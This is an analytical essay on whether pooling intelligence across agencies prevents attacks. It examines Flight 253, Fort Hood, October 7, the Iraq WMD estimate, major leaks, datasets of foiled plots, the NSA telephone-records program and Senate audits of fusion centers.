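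Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the 9/11 Commission, largely agreed. In *Testimony before the Senate Commerce Committee* (Hamilton and Kean, 2010), given less than four weeks after the attack, they said the case was apparently not a repeat of the earlier failures to share intelligence. They described the intelligence agencies as "awash with data" and said the most urgent need was better analysis. But they said it was unclear whether the NSA had widely shared the intercepted conversations mentioned in news reports.

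Kean and Hamilton are important witnesses because they had made poor sharing central to their account of September 11. But they had also championed the reforms, so they had some reason to believe that sharing had improved. The same is true of Blair, who ran the reformed system and told senators that the agencies had shared their intelligence but failed to understand it.

Two members of the Senate committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, rejected Blair's account. Both had served on the congressional inquiry into September 11, and they thought some of the same errors had recurred. The committee's leaders, Feinstein and Bond, had already complained in a joint statement that some CIA material and signals intelligence "never reached the proper places". The FBI analyst in the table could not open reports in the bureau's own systems because her computer profile was misconfigured.

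The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Chambliss and Burr accepted that the CIA and the NCTC both had access to all the relevant reports. The undelivered CIA report mattered because, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, officers at other agencies who followed Yemen might have made the connection if they had received it. Sharing had therefore worked for the two agencies mainly responsible for analyzing terrorism, which both missed the plot, but had worked less well for others who might have caught their mistake.

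### Too many reports and no one in charge

Each day the NCTC received thousands of pieces of intelligence and put more than 350 people on the watchlist, according to Blair and Leiter. Nearly all of those people looked more dangerous on paper than Abdulmutallab did. The Intelligence Community Review Panel disliked the phrase "connect the dots" because it leaves out this volume. The panel preferred the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, in which the true signals were buried in noise.

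Even with access to the reports, NCTC analysts could not search them together. They could use more than 28 databases and systems, most with a separate login, and had to search each one and compare the results themselves. The software looked for exact terms, so an analyst could not ask it to list everyone with possible ties to AQAP who had a passport or visa that would let them into the United States.

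Flight 253 is weaker evidence against integrating data than the phrase "failure despite sharing" suggests. The NCTC had permission to see almost everything, but no system compared new reports with everything the government already held. The panel wanted a system that would find links before an officer thought to look for them, and believed that routine use of it would almost certainly have helped to identify Abdulmutallab. Its first step toward that goal was a single tool for searching across the existing databases. The panel's position is one of the strongest pieces of official support for using AI to match records.

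Better matching would not have settled who should act. The panel found that the CIA's watchlisting officers assumed the regional division had already looked for damaging information, and saw their own job as formatting his nomination. The NCTC's watchlisting officers relied on the CIA to have done the analysis, and the Terrorist Screening Center relied on the strength of whatever it received.

The CIA and the NCTC both analyzed all the government's terrorism intelligence and were supposed to check each other, but neither had sole responsibility for following a threat to the end. NCTC officials told the Senate committee that no single organization had full responsibility for connecting related intelligence. Chambliss and Burr thought this position showed a failure to understand the center's mission.

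Connecting the reports also might not have kept Abdulmutallab off the plane. Travers was sure it would have put him on the visa and border lists, but only the No Fly List would have barred him from boarding. The Intelligence Community Review Panel judged the intelligence sufficient to nominate him for that list, but was less certain that officials would have approved the nomination. The panel also warned that looser standards would produce more false alarms. Nominations rose sharply after the attack, and warnings became so common that they risked adding to the noise.

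### Fort Hood

Seven weeks before Flight 253, an Army psychiatrist, Major Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. The FBI had intercepted messages he sent to Aulaqi. The Intelligence Community Review Panel thought an automatic alert comparing new messages with earlier ones could have linked the two men's communications as they arrived. It also found that officers were confused about the rules for handling information on Americans. Many seemed to have the authority they needed but were too cautious to use it, much as agents before 2001 had overestimated the wall between intelligence and criminal cases.

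A separate commission found that even two offices of the same agency could fail to combine what they knew. *Lessons from Fort Hood* (Winter, 2012), by the commission's deputy chair, describes how the FBI's San Diego office sent Hasan's first two messages to the Washington office in January 2009. A supervisor there took nearly 50 days to read the lead, and the investigator he gave it to took another 90. The investigator then cleared Hasan after four hours' work, unaware that a database held the rest of the correspondence. The San Diego office thought the review was "slim", but each office believed the other was responsible for Hasan, and neither did anything more.

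### October 7, 2023

Israel's intelligence failure before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, had less to do with finding reports than with assessing them. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass invasion from Gaza, code-named Jericho Wall. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* in November 2023 that the document ran to about 40 pages and had circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, but officials judged that Hamas could not carry out the plan.

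In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but considered the scenario imaginary. Bergman and Goldman could not establish whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had seen the plan, so it may have spread across the intelligence agencies without reaching the top of the government.

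The Israeli military published its own inquiries in February 2025. Investigators found that officers had long believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. The officers' worst case was a ground attack from up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than sixty routes. The night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed that Hamas fighters were activating Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Commanders discussed this and other signs that night and decided they did not point to an imminent attack.

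The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reached similar conclusions about itself in March 2025. It had received versions of the Hamas plan in 2018 and 2022 but never treated the plan as a threat to prepare for. During the night it warned other security bodies about the SIM cards, but it did not expect an invasion.

Because the military was judging its own conduct, a new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, asked a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman to review the inquiries. In November 2025 the panel reported that some were inadequate, but it agreed that the military had failed to give warning despite having exceptionally good intelligence.

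A shared database could have shown the plan, the exercise and the SIM cards together. But the analyst had already matched the exercise to the plan, and her superior still disagreed about what the match meant. Software would have helped only if it had given the plan more weight than the officers did, or if someone had been required to act on her warning. A system trained on years of official assessments might well have learned to discount the plan too.

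### Shared misjudgment: the 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. In 2005, the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

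The prewar estimate on Iraq was a joint one, and so a form of integrated judgment. In its 2004 report, the Senate intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed "group think", a shared assumption that Iraq had active weapons programs. Analysts read ambiguous evidence as confirmation and discounted evidence against the assumption. They also built new assessments on old ones without carrying forward the original doubts.

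The claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories shows how information from one unreliable source can spread. It came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. German intelligence passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out about 100 reports based on them without checking whether he was reliable. Analysts at other agencies used the reports, the estimate repeated the claim, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations in February 2003.

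A second source on the laboratories was also a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice about him in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report. Analysts still cited him in the estimate, and his claims also appeared in Powell's speech. Readers who saw many reports could easily think that many people had confirmed the story. Silberman and Robb's commission found the same problem in the president's daily briefings. Such correlated errors weaken the case for pooling, because more reports add little if they all come from the same person.

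Some agencies did disagree, and the estimate recorded their dissents:

- The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. It also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious.
- The Energy Department, which had the government's leading experts on uranium enrichment, thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for centrifuges. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets.
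- Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver biological weapons.

The dissents are the best evidence for letting several agencies reach their own judgments. The Energy Department could challenge the claim about the tubes because it had its own specialists and the right to publish their view. If the government had merged those specialists into a single body that issued one opinion, their objection might have disappeared during drafting. But the Energy Department still wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and no agency objected to the main claims about chemical and biological weapons, which were also wrong.

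Poor sharing also contributed to the Iraq failure, so too much integration does not fully explain it. The Senate committee found that the CIA abused its position by withholding information from other agencies' analysts. Some CIA officers seriously doubted Curveball, but their doubts did not spread as widely as his claims.

One response to the danger of shared misjudgment is to pool information about sources as well as conclusions. If each report carries a permanent identifier for the person behind it, analysts can see that a hundred reports come from one defector, and they can attach a warning about him to every assessment that relied on him. US intelligence agencies adopted part of this remedy in 2007, when new directives required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The 2004 reform act had already required the director of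 national intelligence to set up a process for alternative analysis.

Recording dissent helps only if decision-makers see it and take it seriously. Days after the classified estimate appeared, the CIA released a public version that mentioned disagreement about the tubes but did not name the dissenting agencies. After failing to foresee the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence service set up a unit to argue against prevailing views. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took Israel by surprise.

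### Exposure: Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

When more people can open a file, more people can steal it. Three large leaks from US agencies show this danger, but wide access contributed differently to each.

Chelsea Manning's leak is the clearest case of a failure caused by sharing. In 2010 Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department had made the cables available on a secret Defense Department network as part of the effort to share more information after September 11. Manning was studying militias near Baghdad and had little use for most of the cables, but could open them and copy them onto discs. Under the older arrangements, Manning could still have taken many of the military reports but would have had much more trouble getting the cables.

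Edward Snowden's access came partly from his job as a systems administrator, which included moving files. He was working as an NSA contractor in Hawaii in 2013. NSA officials later said that many of the documents had been on an internal site where analysts shared them. Wide sharing made the collection easier to find, but running any large computer system, even a closed one, requires trusting some administrators. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, although journalists published only a small fraction of that number.

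Jack Teixeira was a low-ranking computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, in online chat groups before his arrest in April 2023. He needed a high clearance to maintain the network, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. The Air Force inspector general found that his unit had blurred this distinction by giving technicians intelligence briefings to help them understand the mission better. Supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop. Some people in the unit knew enough to be worried but did not fully report what they knew. The inspector general thought that a proper report could have shortened the leak by months.

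The usual reply is that agencies can share data without letting everyone read everything. In April 2010, the month before Manning's arrest, the Intelligence Community Review Panel called for a common way to identify each user and for data tags showing what access rights a reader needed. The panel thought this was probably the key step toward overcoming agencies' legitimate fears about exposure. With such controls, an analyst in Iraq could have searched for cables about Iraqi militias without being able to download cables from every embassy. An audit trail, which logs what each person opens and copies, could have alerted security staff to the mass downloading.

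These controls would have worked best against Manning, who had ordinary access and copied files in bulk. They are weaker against an administrator like Snowden, who may be able to get around them, so after his leak the NSA announced that it would require two people for some sensitive tasks. In Teixeira's case, people had already noticed the behavior that an audit trail is supposed to reveal, and another alert might have gone to the same supervisors.

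Leaks also lead agencies to stop sharing. The State Department cut its cable database off from the military network in 2010, after Manning's disclosures. Fear of exposure can have the same effect before any leak. In the Fort Hood case, an investigator misread "Comm Officer" in Hasan's record as "communications officer", when it meant "commissioned officer". Winter explained that the lead agent then worried that Hasan might be able to read intelligence reports, and so decided not to send one about him to the Defense Department and other agencies.

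### What these cases can and cannot settle

Flight 253 and October 7 show that a government can miss a plot even after its agencies have shared the evidence. But sharing can still be valuable. If the embassy had kept the father's warning in its own files, the NCTC would have had no record of Abdulmutallab, and border officers would have had no reason to question him.

The cases also call for different remedies, so one central system would not be the right response to all of them. The reports about Abdulmutallab needed to be matched, which a machine could do across separate databases. Israeli commanders needed a reason to doubt what they believed about Hamas, and the two FBI offices needed to know which of them was in charge. In the Iraq case, pooling more reports might have made a false conclusion look better supported.

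Nor can a handful of failures show how often integration helps, since a plot that analysts stopped may never become public.

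## Hindsight, selection and the record of foiled plots

Investigators who open the files after an attack already know which reports mattered. This exposes them to hindsight bias, a danger the 9/11 Commission acknowledged in its report. Investigators also rarely open the files on threats that came to nothing. This creates selection bias, because the same gaps between agencies may have existed on the days when no one attacked. Either bias can make stovepiping look like a bigger cause of disaster than it was.

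Several groups of researchers have tried to avoid these problems by compiling records of plots that failed. According to these records, plots were mostly foiled through tips and informants, and seldom by analysts who pieced together scattered clues.

### How hindsight picks out the right clues

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of how clues look before and after an attack. She wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". In September 1941, when American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each. After December 7 the message looked like a plan for a bombing raid. At the time, though, Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships in other ports, and some officers in Washington thought the areas were only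 a way to shorten cables. Other intelligence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union.

Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in experiments he published in 1975. He gave people a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew anything about, and asked them to estimate the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Before the other groups made their estimates, Fischhoff told each of them that a different one of the outcomes had happened.

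On average, people who had not heard an outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those who had the same facts but believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. Belief in a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that outcome from 21 to 38 percent. Believing an outcome also changed which facts in the passage people judged relevant. The bias persisted in follow-up experiments when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

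Members of an inquiry can't simply decide to ignore what they know about the outcome. A fairer test would give analysts the old reports without the outcome, mixed with reports about threats that came to nothing. Anyone who tests a defensive AI on past attacks has the same problem, because a model trained on accounts of September 11 already associates Mihdhar's name with the attacks.

### Why failures alone prove little

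Suppose an inquiry into ten attacks finds that agencies failed to share an important clue in eight of them. If agencies also fail to share a comparable clue in 80 percent of the threats that come to nothing, the failure does not distinguish attacks from false alarms. If they fail to do so in only 20 percent of those threats, poor sharing looks much more dangerous. Inquiries seldom work out the rate for threats that come to nothing.

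A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center points out that hindsight cannot show whether taking a missed opportunity would have prevented an attack. It recommends studying unsuccessful plots as well as successful attacks.

Erik Dahl, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, has compared intelligence failures with successes. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he found that American intelligence officers had analyzed and presented relevant information before both Pearl Harbor and the battle of Midway six months later. The main difference was that commanders, especially Admiral Chester Nimitz, were receptive to the warnings before Midway. Dahl also rejects Wohlstetter's emphasis on noise. According to *Constructing Cassandra*, a CIA review that covers his book, he thinks the government had not collected intelligence specific enough to warn of the Pearl Harbor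 attack. If he is right, better sorting of existing reports would not have been enough to provide that warning.

### Are some failures inevitable?

Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in a 1978 article in *World Politics* that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and leaders often reject warnings that conflict with what they expect. Fixing one kind of error tends to encourage another. An agency that has missed an attack can issue more warnings, but after enough false alarms officials stop listening. Merging agencies may reduce duplication but leaves fewer independent opinions. Procedures adopted after a disaster decay as people return to old habits.

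Betts thought reforms could bring modest improvements, but he also advised governments to prepare for surprise. His argument counts against any promise to prevent every attack. It leaves open how many attacks a particular reform would prevent, and that number could still be high enough to justify the cost.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied similar reasoning to September 11. In an August 2004 *New York Times* review of the 9/11 Commission's report, he argued that the commission's own account did not support its proposals for reorganization. He blamed the huge volume of information, legitimate fears of spies, and agencies' habit of hoarding what they knew, while the commissioners blamed the lack of anyone in charge. He expected centralization to slow the delivery of intelligence to the president and reduce competition between analysts.

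Of Posner's arguments, the one about volume has held up worst, because software has improved enormously since he doubted that even linked databases could handle so much information. But better software does little to stop spies, hoarding or the loss of competing opinions. Posner also wanted a domestic intelligence agency separate from the FBI, so he did not oppose all new institutions.

Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) answers the charge of hindsight with documents written before the September 11 attacks. She examined a dozen unclassified studies of US intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, which made 340 recommendations about intelligence agencies. By the time of the attacks, the government had fully carried out only 35 and had taken no action on 268. The studies found, among other defects, that the agencies failed to work together and had too few human sources. Zegart attributed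 the inaction to bureaucracies' resistance to change, politicians' weak incentives to reform them, and the division of power within the federal government.

Her evidence largely refutes the claim that nobody could have seen these weaknesses in advance. It does not solve the selection problem, because the agencies had the same weaknesses when they stopped other plots in the 1990s. A commission can also recommend a reform that would have made no difference. Betts and Zegart could both be right, since the defects may have been real and fixable, but fixing them might still have left the country open to surprise.

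### Counting the plots that failed

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) collects 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against Americans from 1987 to October 2010, excluding those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The cases come from press reports, government statements and court records. Dahl counted a plot as unsuccessful if it never took place, or if it killed none of its targets and caused no significant destruction. Fifteen plots failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and Dahl could not determine why 24 failed.

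Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, including 89 domestic plots. Dahl recorded everything that helped stop each plot, so one plot could count in several categories. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped in 66 of the 89 domestic cases. Intercepted communications helped in 11, and chance encounters with police in eight. Intelligence from overseas and the interrogation of detainees each helped in seven.

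Dahl concluded that the usual explanation of intelligence failure is wrong. In his view, officials stop plots when they obtain precise information about what particular people are planning, and the information needed to stop the next attack "has probably not yet been collected". But he admitted that a dataset of failed plots alone cannot show that informants are less common in successful attacks.

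*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) partly avoids that problem by including attacks that went ahead. It restates a study the same team first published in 2010 and covers 86 plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009. Authorities stopped 68 of them, and 18 reached execution. Plots qualified only if the plotters intended casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Several project staff independently reviewed each case to check the coding.

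Law enforcement noticed the first clue in 35 of the 68 foiled plots, the public in 20 and intelligence agencies in 13. The clue was often explicit. In 29 cases someone reported a specific plot, or the plotters revealed it themselves by asking an undercover agent for help, making threats or looking for partners online. Another 12 plots were discovered during investigations of other crimes, half of them ordinary matters such as traffic stops and parole violations. Only one case began with a report of someone apparently scouting a target.

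Strom and colleagues found references to earlier clues in seven of the 18 plots that went ahead. In four of these, including September 11, Flight 253 and Fort Hood, authorities had not fully pursued or shared the clues. In the other three, officials had already detained, investigated or supervised the attacker. Strom and colleagues found no sign of a usable early clue in the public record for the remaining 11. Pooling files could have helped in those cases only if an agency held a clue that never became public.

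### Records that run into the 2020s

Later datasets are larger. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes and plots in the United States from 1990 to 2021, including threats that never went further and successful attacks. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief by Martha Crenshaw, Dahl and Margaret Wilson, covers 121 jihadist plots from 1993 to 2017. The table compares their findings with those of the earlier studies.

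| Dataset | Plots covered | How authorities learned of or stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 89 domestic plots stopped by outsiders, 1987–2010 | Informants, undercover agents or tips 74%; intercepts 12%; chance encounters 9% (categories overlap) |
| Strom and colleagues | 68 foiled plots, 1999–2009 | First clue from federal law enforcement 29%; the public 29%; state or local police 22%; intelligence 19% |
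| START | Foiled jihadist plots, 1993–2017 | Surveillance 36%; informants 29%; community or family tips 17%; intervention in the field 13%; separate investigations 4% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Foiled mass-casualty plots, 1990–2021 | Community tips 33%; informants or undercover agents 25%; separate investigations 14%; social media 10%; family or friends 10% |

Surveillance leads the START list but accounts for only about 2 percent of mass-casualty cases in the data from Jensen and colleagues. The difference is partly due to coding, because Jensen and colleagues recorded how police first learned of a plot, while START recorded the main way it was foiled. An investigation that begins with a tip may rely on surveillance for the next year. The FBI also watched suspected jihadists more closely than other extremists after 2001, so it had less need for tips from the public.

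Tips matter even more outside terrorism. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* draws on 640 coded US cases from 1995 to 2020, including school and workplace plots. Reports from the public stopped almost two-thirds of the foiled plots, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*. The cases include many school threats, which classmates are well placed to overhear.

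Jensen and colleagues compared foiled plots with successful ones, which Dahl could not do. They found that an informant or a tip from a bystander reduced a plot's likelihood of success by more than 90 percent. The comparison still overstates the effect of informants, because some plots exist only as stings and cannot succeed when the FBI supplies the bomb.

The same data show the success rate of plots falling from 48 percent in the 1990s to 25 percent in the most recent decade. The decline could reflect better integration after the post-2001 reforms, but the trend does not isolate the effect of sharing because the mix of plots also changed. Mass-casualty plots have become the most common type, and police foil 64 percent of them, compared with 14 percent of property crimes. The FBI also made heavy use of informants in these years.

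More recent counts don't settle this question. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identified 74 attacks and disrupted plots in 2025. An analysis in CTC Sentinel (2025) covers thwarted jihadist plots in Europe from January 2022 to March 2025 and focuses on the growing number of minors involved.

### What sharing added after the first clue

A first clue is often too weak to justify a full investigation, so Strom and colleagues also coded what triggered the full investigation. The first clue was enough in 31 of the 68 foiled plots. In another 34, officers found the decisive evidence by following up with searches, surveillance or interrogation. Only three full investigations began because a suspect's name turned up in another terrorism case or in intelligence records, which is what the researchers meant by "connecting the dots".

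Links helped more often than the figure of three in 68 suggests, though that figure is still striking for anyone who wants to build a central system to find them. In the same study, 17 plots first came to light through a connection to known or suspected terrorists or to earlier terrorist activity. Some of those connections could have come from comparing records. The researchers also warned that public sources underestimate the value of database searches, and they did not conclude that money spent on them was wasted.

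Agencies also share information in ways that don't require matching scattered clues. In January 2006, a clerk at a New Jersey electronics store was copying a customer's video onto a DVD when he saw men firing what he took to be automatic rifles, and he called the police. Local officers sent a copy to state homeland security officials, and it then went to the FBI, which placed two informants with the men and watched them for 15 months. In May 2007 the FBI arrested six men for plotting to attack the Fort Dix army base. The plan might have gone ahead if the video had stayed at the local police station.

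The case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, depended more on sharing between agencies. Dahl writes that British intelligence passed on a tip about an email account in Pakistan that Zazi was also writing to. FBI agents followed him as he drove from Colorado to New York, and local police reportedly helped by stopping him for speeding.

Then officers from the New York Police Department's intelligence division questioned an imam about Zazi without telling federal officials. The imam warned Zazi, and the FBI had to arrest him sooner than it had planned. Agencies that had shared intelligence well still interfered with each other because no one controlled the whole operation. The episode supports unified authority over a single case, which is much narrower than giving one body authority over all counterterrorism.

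Dahl (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, extended his count to 230 unsuccessful plots and attacks in the United States from September 11 through 2020. Law enforcement stopped 14 of the 16 in 2020, and the FBI or one of its Joint Terrorism Task Forces most often led the effort. These task forces put federal and local officers on the same cases, so their record is evidence for a local form of integration. Dahl gave most of the credit for thwarted plots to law enforcement, especially state and local police, and considered the Department of Homeland Security's role secondary.

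Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011) read much the same history differently. Their Heritage Foundation report, *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, credited the foiled plots "overwhelmingly" to the Bush administration's policies on information sharing and intelligence gathering. Both accounts can fit a case like Fort Dix, in which a member of the public supplied the clue and several agencies passed it on. Fusion centers also claim credit for foiling some plots. To divide the credit fairly, a researcher would need to know what would have happened without each contributor, and case files rarely show that.

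### What the plot records leave out

Secrecy probably lowers the share of plots credited to intelligence agencies. A plot that reaches court leaves a public record, while one the CIA breaks up abroad may leave none. In 16 of his 73 overseas cases and eight of his 103 domestic ones, Dahl could not establish why the plot failed. In 2010 Dana Priest, a *Washington Post* reporter, said she had asked intelligence officials for examples of foiled plots, even in general terms, and received none.

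Stings distort the figures in the other direction. START found 12 plots that authorities knew about from the first expression of intent but allowed to run to the final stage. In most of them, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the plotter to use them. Critics suspect that some of these people would never have attacked anyone without the FBI's help. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) addresses this dispute by comparing unsuccessful plotters with people who killed. Dahl notes that courts have dismissed few terrorism cases for entrapment. But a person can be legally guilty and still have been incapable of an attack on his own. If stings create some plots, the datasets overstate informants' role in preventing attacks.

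Researchers also have to decide whether a plot was real. Dahl included six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had trained at an al Qaeda camp in 2001. The FBI arrested them after one sent an email about a coming "big meal", but it found no firm evidence that they were planning an attack. A note on plot data from the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* warns that a case can look quite different at trial than when news first broke, and recommends updating each entry as new information comes out.

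The record of foiled plots leaves out plots that never began, and this omission matters most for the argument about integration. If a shared watchlist leads a consular officer to refuse a visa, the applicant may give up before planning anything, and no dataset records that as a success. Tips and informants need an active plot to report, so they get more credit in studies of plots than screening and deterrence do.

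### The telephone-records program

Reviews of the NSA's telephone-records program avoid some of the secrecy problem because the reviewers could see classified files. After September 11, the NSA collected records of a large share of Americans' calls in one place. The records listed numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Analysts could start with a suspicious number and trace its contacts. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the program, officials said it and a separate program aimed at foreigners abroad had contributed to 54 terrorism cases.

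The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The program had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group, but he was not plotting an attack. A White House review group had concluded a month earlier that the program was not essential to preventing attacks.

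Officials had argued that such a program would have revealed Mihdhar's presence in San Diego in 2000, because he called a number in Yemen that the NSA was already monitoring. The board answered that the government could have traced calls to a known number without collecting everyone's records. It blamed the failure mainly on poor information sharing. Rachel Brand, a dissenting board member, objected that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, since investigators could also use the records to rule out connections to people in the United States.

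The board judged the program aimed at foreigners more favorably. In July 2014 it credited that program with helping to find Zazi. The NSA was monitoring the email account in Pakistan when he wrote to it for advice about explosives, and the agency promptly passed the lead to the FBI. Monitoring a specific target and sharing the lead quickly had helped to find him, which the much larger collection of telephone records had not done.

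Congress ended the bulk program in 2015 and replaced its central store with a searchable network. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to query them about particular numbers. The new version did little better. The board reported in 2020 that the new program had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those leads resulted in an investigation.

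## Audits of fusion centers and the national reforms

Studies of foiled plots rarely show what the institutions built after 2001 contributed. Auditors have examined those institutions directly, starting with their files and budgets. Congressional staff, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, have reviewed fusion centers many times. Their reviews provide good evidence about cost, reporting and misuse, but much less about whether the centers prevent attacks.

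### How a fusion center works

States and cities own the fusion centers, but the centers depend on federal help. *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union (Dansky, 2012), lists what the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provides, including staff, training, security clearances, access to federal computer systems and grants. Most people working in a center are state or local police officers and analysts. Many centers also have a DHS intelligence officer and someone from the FBI, and some have firefighters or public health staff.

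The centers vary greatly in size. One of the largest, in Norwalk, California, had more than 80 full-time staff in 2012 and combined information from 166 law enforcement departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized*.

Most of the information a fusion center receives is routine, such as arrest records, notes from traffic stops, calls from the public and federal bulletins. Suppose a patrol officer finds the theft of the four water company uniforms odd and files a suspicious activity report. An analyst at the center checks whether the report meets the federal criteria for a possible link to terrorism. If it does, the analyst enters it in a shared system, and the FBI's local Joint Terrorism Task Force decides whether to investigate.

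If the DHS officer at the center thinks national agencies should also know about the theft, she drafts a "homeland intelligence report" and sends it to headquarters in Washington. From 2009, intelligence reviewers, lawyers, and privacy and civil liberties officials all had to clear such a draft before the department published it to other agencies. She could instead phone an FBI agent she knows, which would be faster but might leave no record for an auditor to count.

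Terrorism leads are rare, so most fusion centers soon began to cover ordinary crime and natural disasters too. A center may therefore be useful to its state even if it does little against terrorism.

### The 2012 Senate investigation

In October 2012, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Democrat Carl Levin and Republican Tom Coburn, published the most detailed audit of fusion centers so far. Its staff worked on the audit for two years and collected the draft homeland intelligence reports that fusion center officers had sent to DHS between April 1, 2009 and April 30, 2010. The figures in the table come from an essay by the political scientist John Mueller that summarizes the results (Mueller (2012), in *Confusion*).

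| Reports from fusion centers, April 2009 to April 2010 | Number |
|---|---|
| Drafts sent to DHS | 610 |
| Unclassified drafts | 574 |
| Unclassified drafts that DHS cancelled | 188 |
| Unclassified reports that DHS accepted | 386 |
| Accepted reports related "in some way" to possible terrorist activity | 94 |
| Terrorism reports that repeated what the FBI already knew | More than a quarter of the 94 |

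DHS never published about 30 percent of the drafts that fusion centers submitted, usually because they contained nothing useful. It rejected nearly half of the drafts about terrorism. The 94 it accepted amount to fewer than two a week from about 70 centers. Texas and California produced more than half of all the drafts, and centers in 19 states sent none. Most of the reports DHS accepted were about drug trafficking or people smuggling. One repeated a months-old Justice Department press release.

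The investigators blamed much of this on poor training and supervision. DHS gave its reporting officers only a week of training before sending them to the centers, and it did not discipline those who repeatedly wrote useless or possibly illegal reports. Headquarters reviewed drafts and blocked most of the worst material, but the review also delayed the rest, often by months. A warning about an imminent attack would have arrived too late to be useful unless someone had also passed it on by phone.

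DHS could not determine how much federal money it had spent on the centers since 2003, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The range was so wide because DHS gave the money to states as part of larger security grants and let each state decide how much to pass on. In 2012, these grants came to more than $780 million, according to Dansky. Some of the spending had little to do with analysis. The San Diego center bought 55 flat-screen televisions, which officials said staff used to watch the news. DHS was also unsure how many centers it had. It counted 72, but at least four were not working well enough to receive a visit.

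The subcommittee's central finding was that none of the reports it reviewed had uncovered a terrorist threat. Its staff also could not identify any case in which a fusion center had helped disrupt an active plot.

In at least one case, the network made an error worse. In 2011 the Illinois center reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into the control system of a local water district. The login was legitimate and came from someone who worked on the system and was on a family vacation. Before the report was corrected, DHS intelligence officials presented it as fact in a daily briefing for Congress and the intelligence agencies. A phone call to the worker would have settled the matter, but the officials relied on the center to check the claim.

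### The replies

A DHS spokesman, Matthew Chandler, called the investigation "fundamentally flawed" and its report out of date. DHS officials objected that the department had edited the reports to protect classified information before handing them over, which limited what the investigators could judge. This is a fair point about the quality of individual reports, although DHS itself had made the edits. The officials also complained that the investigators had ignored how local governments benefit from working with federal intelligence officers, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*.

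Joseph Lieberman, chairman of the parent committee, also rejected the subcommittee's conclusion. He credited fusion centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases" and with hundreds of tips and leads that had contributed to FBI investigations then under way. Dansky replied that his statement left out the findings about civil liberties, missing money and poor oversight. Her reply is accurate but does not answer Lieberman's claim about terrorism cases, which depends on what counts as a "role."

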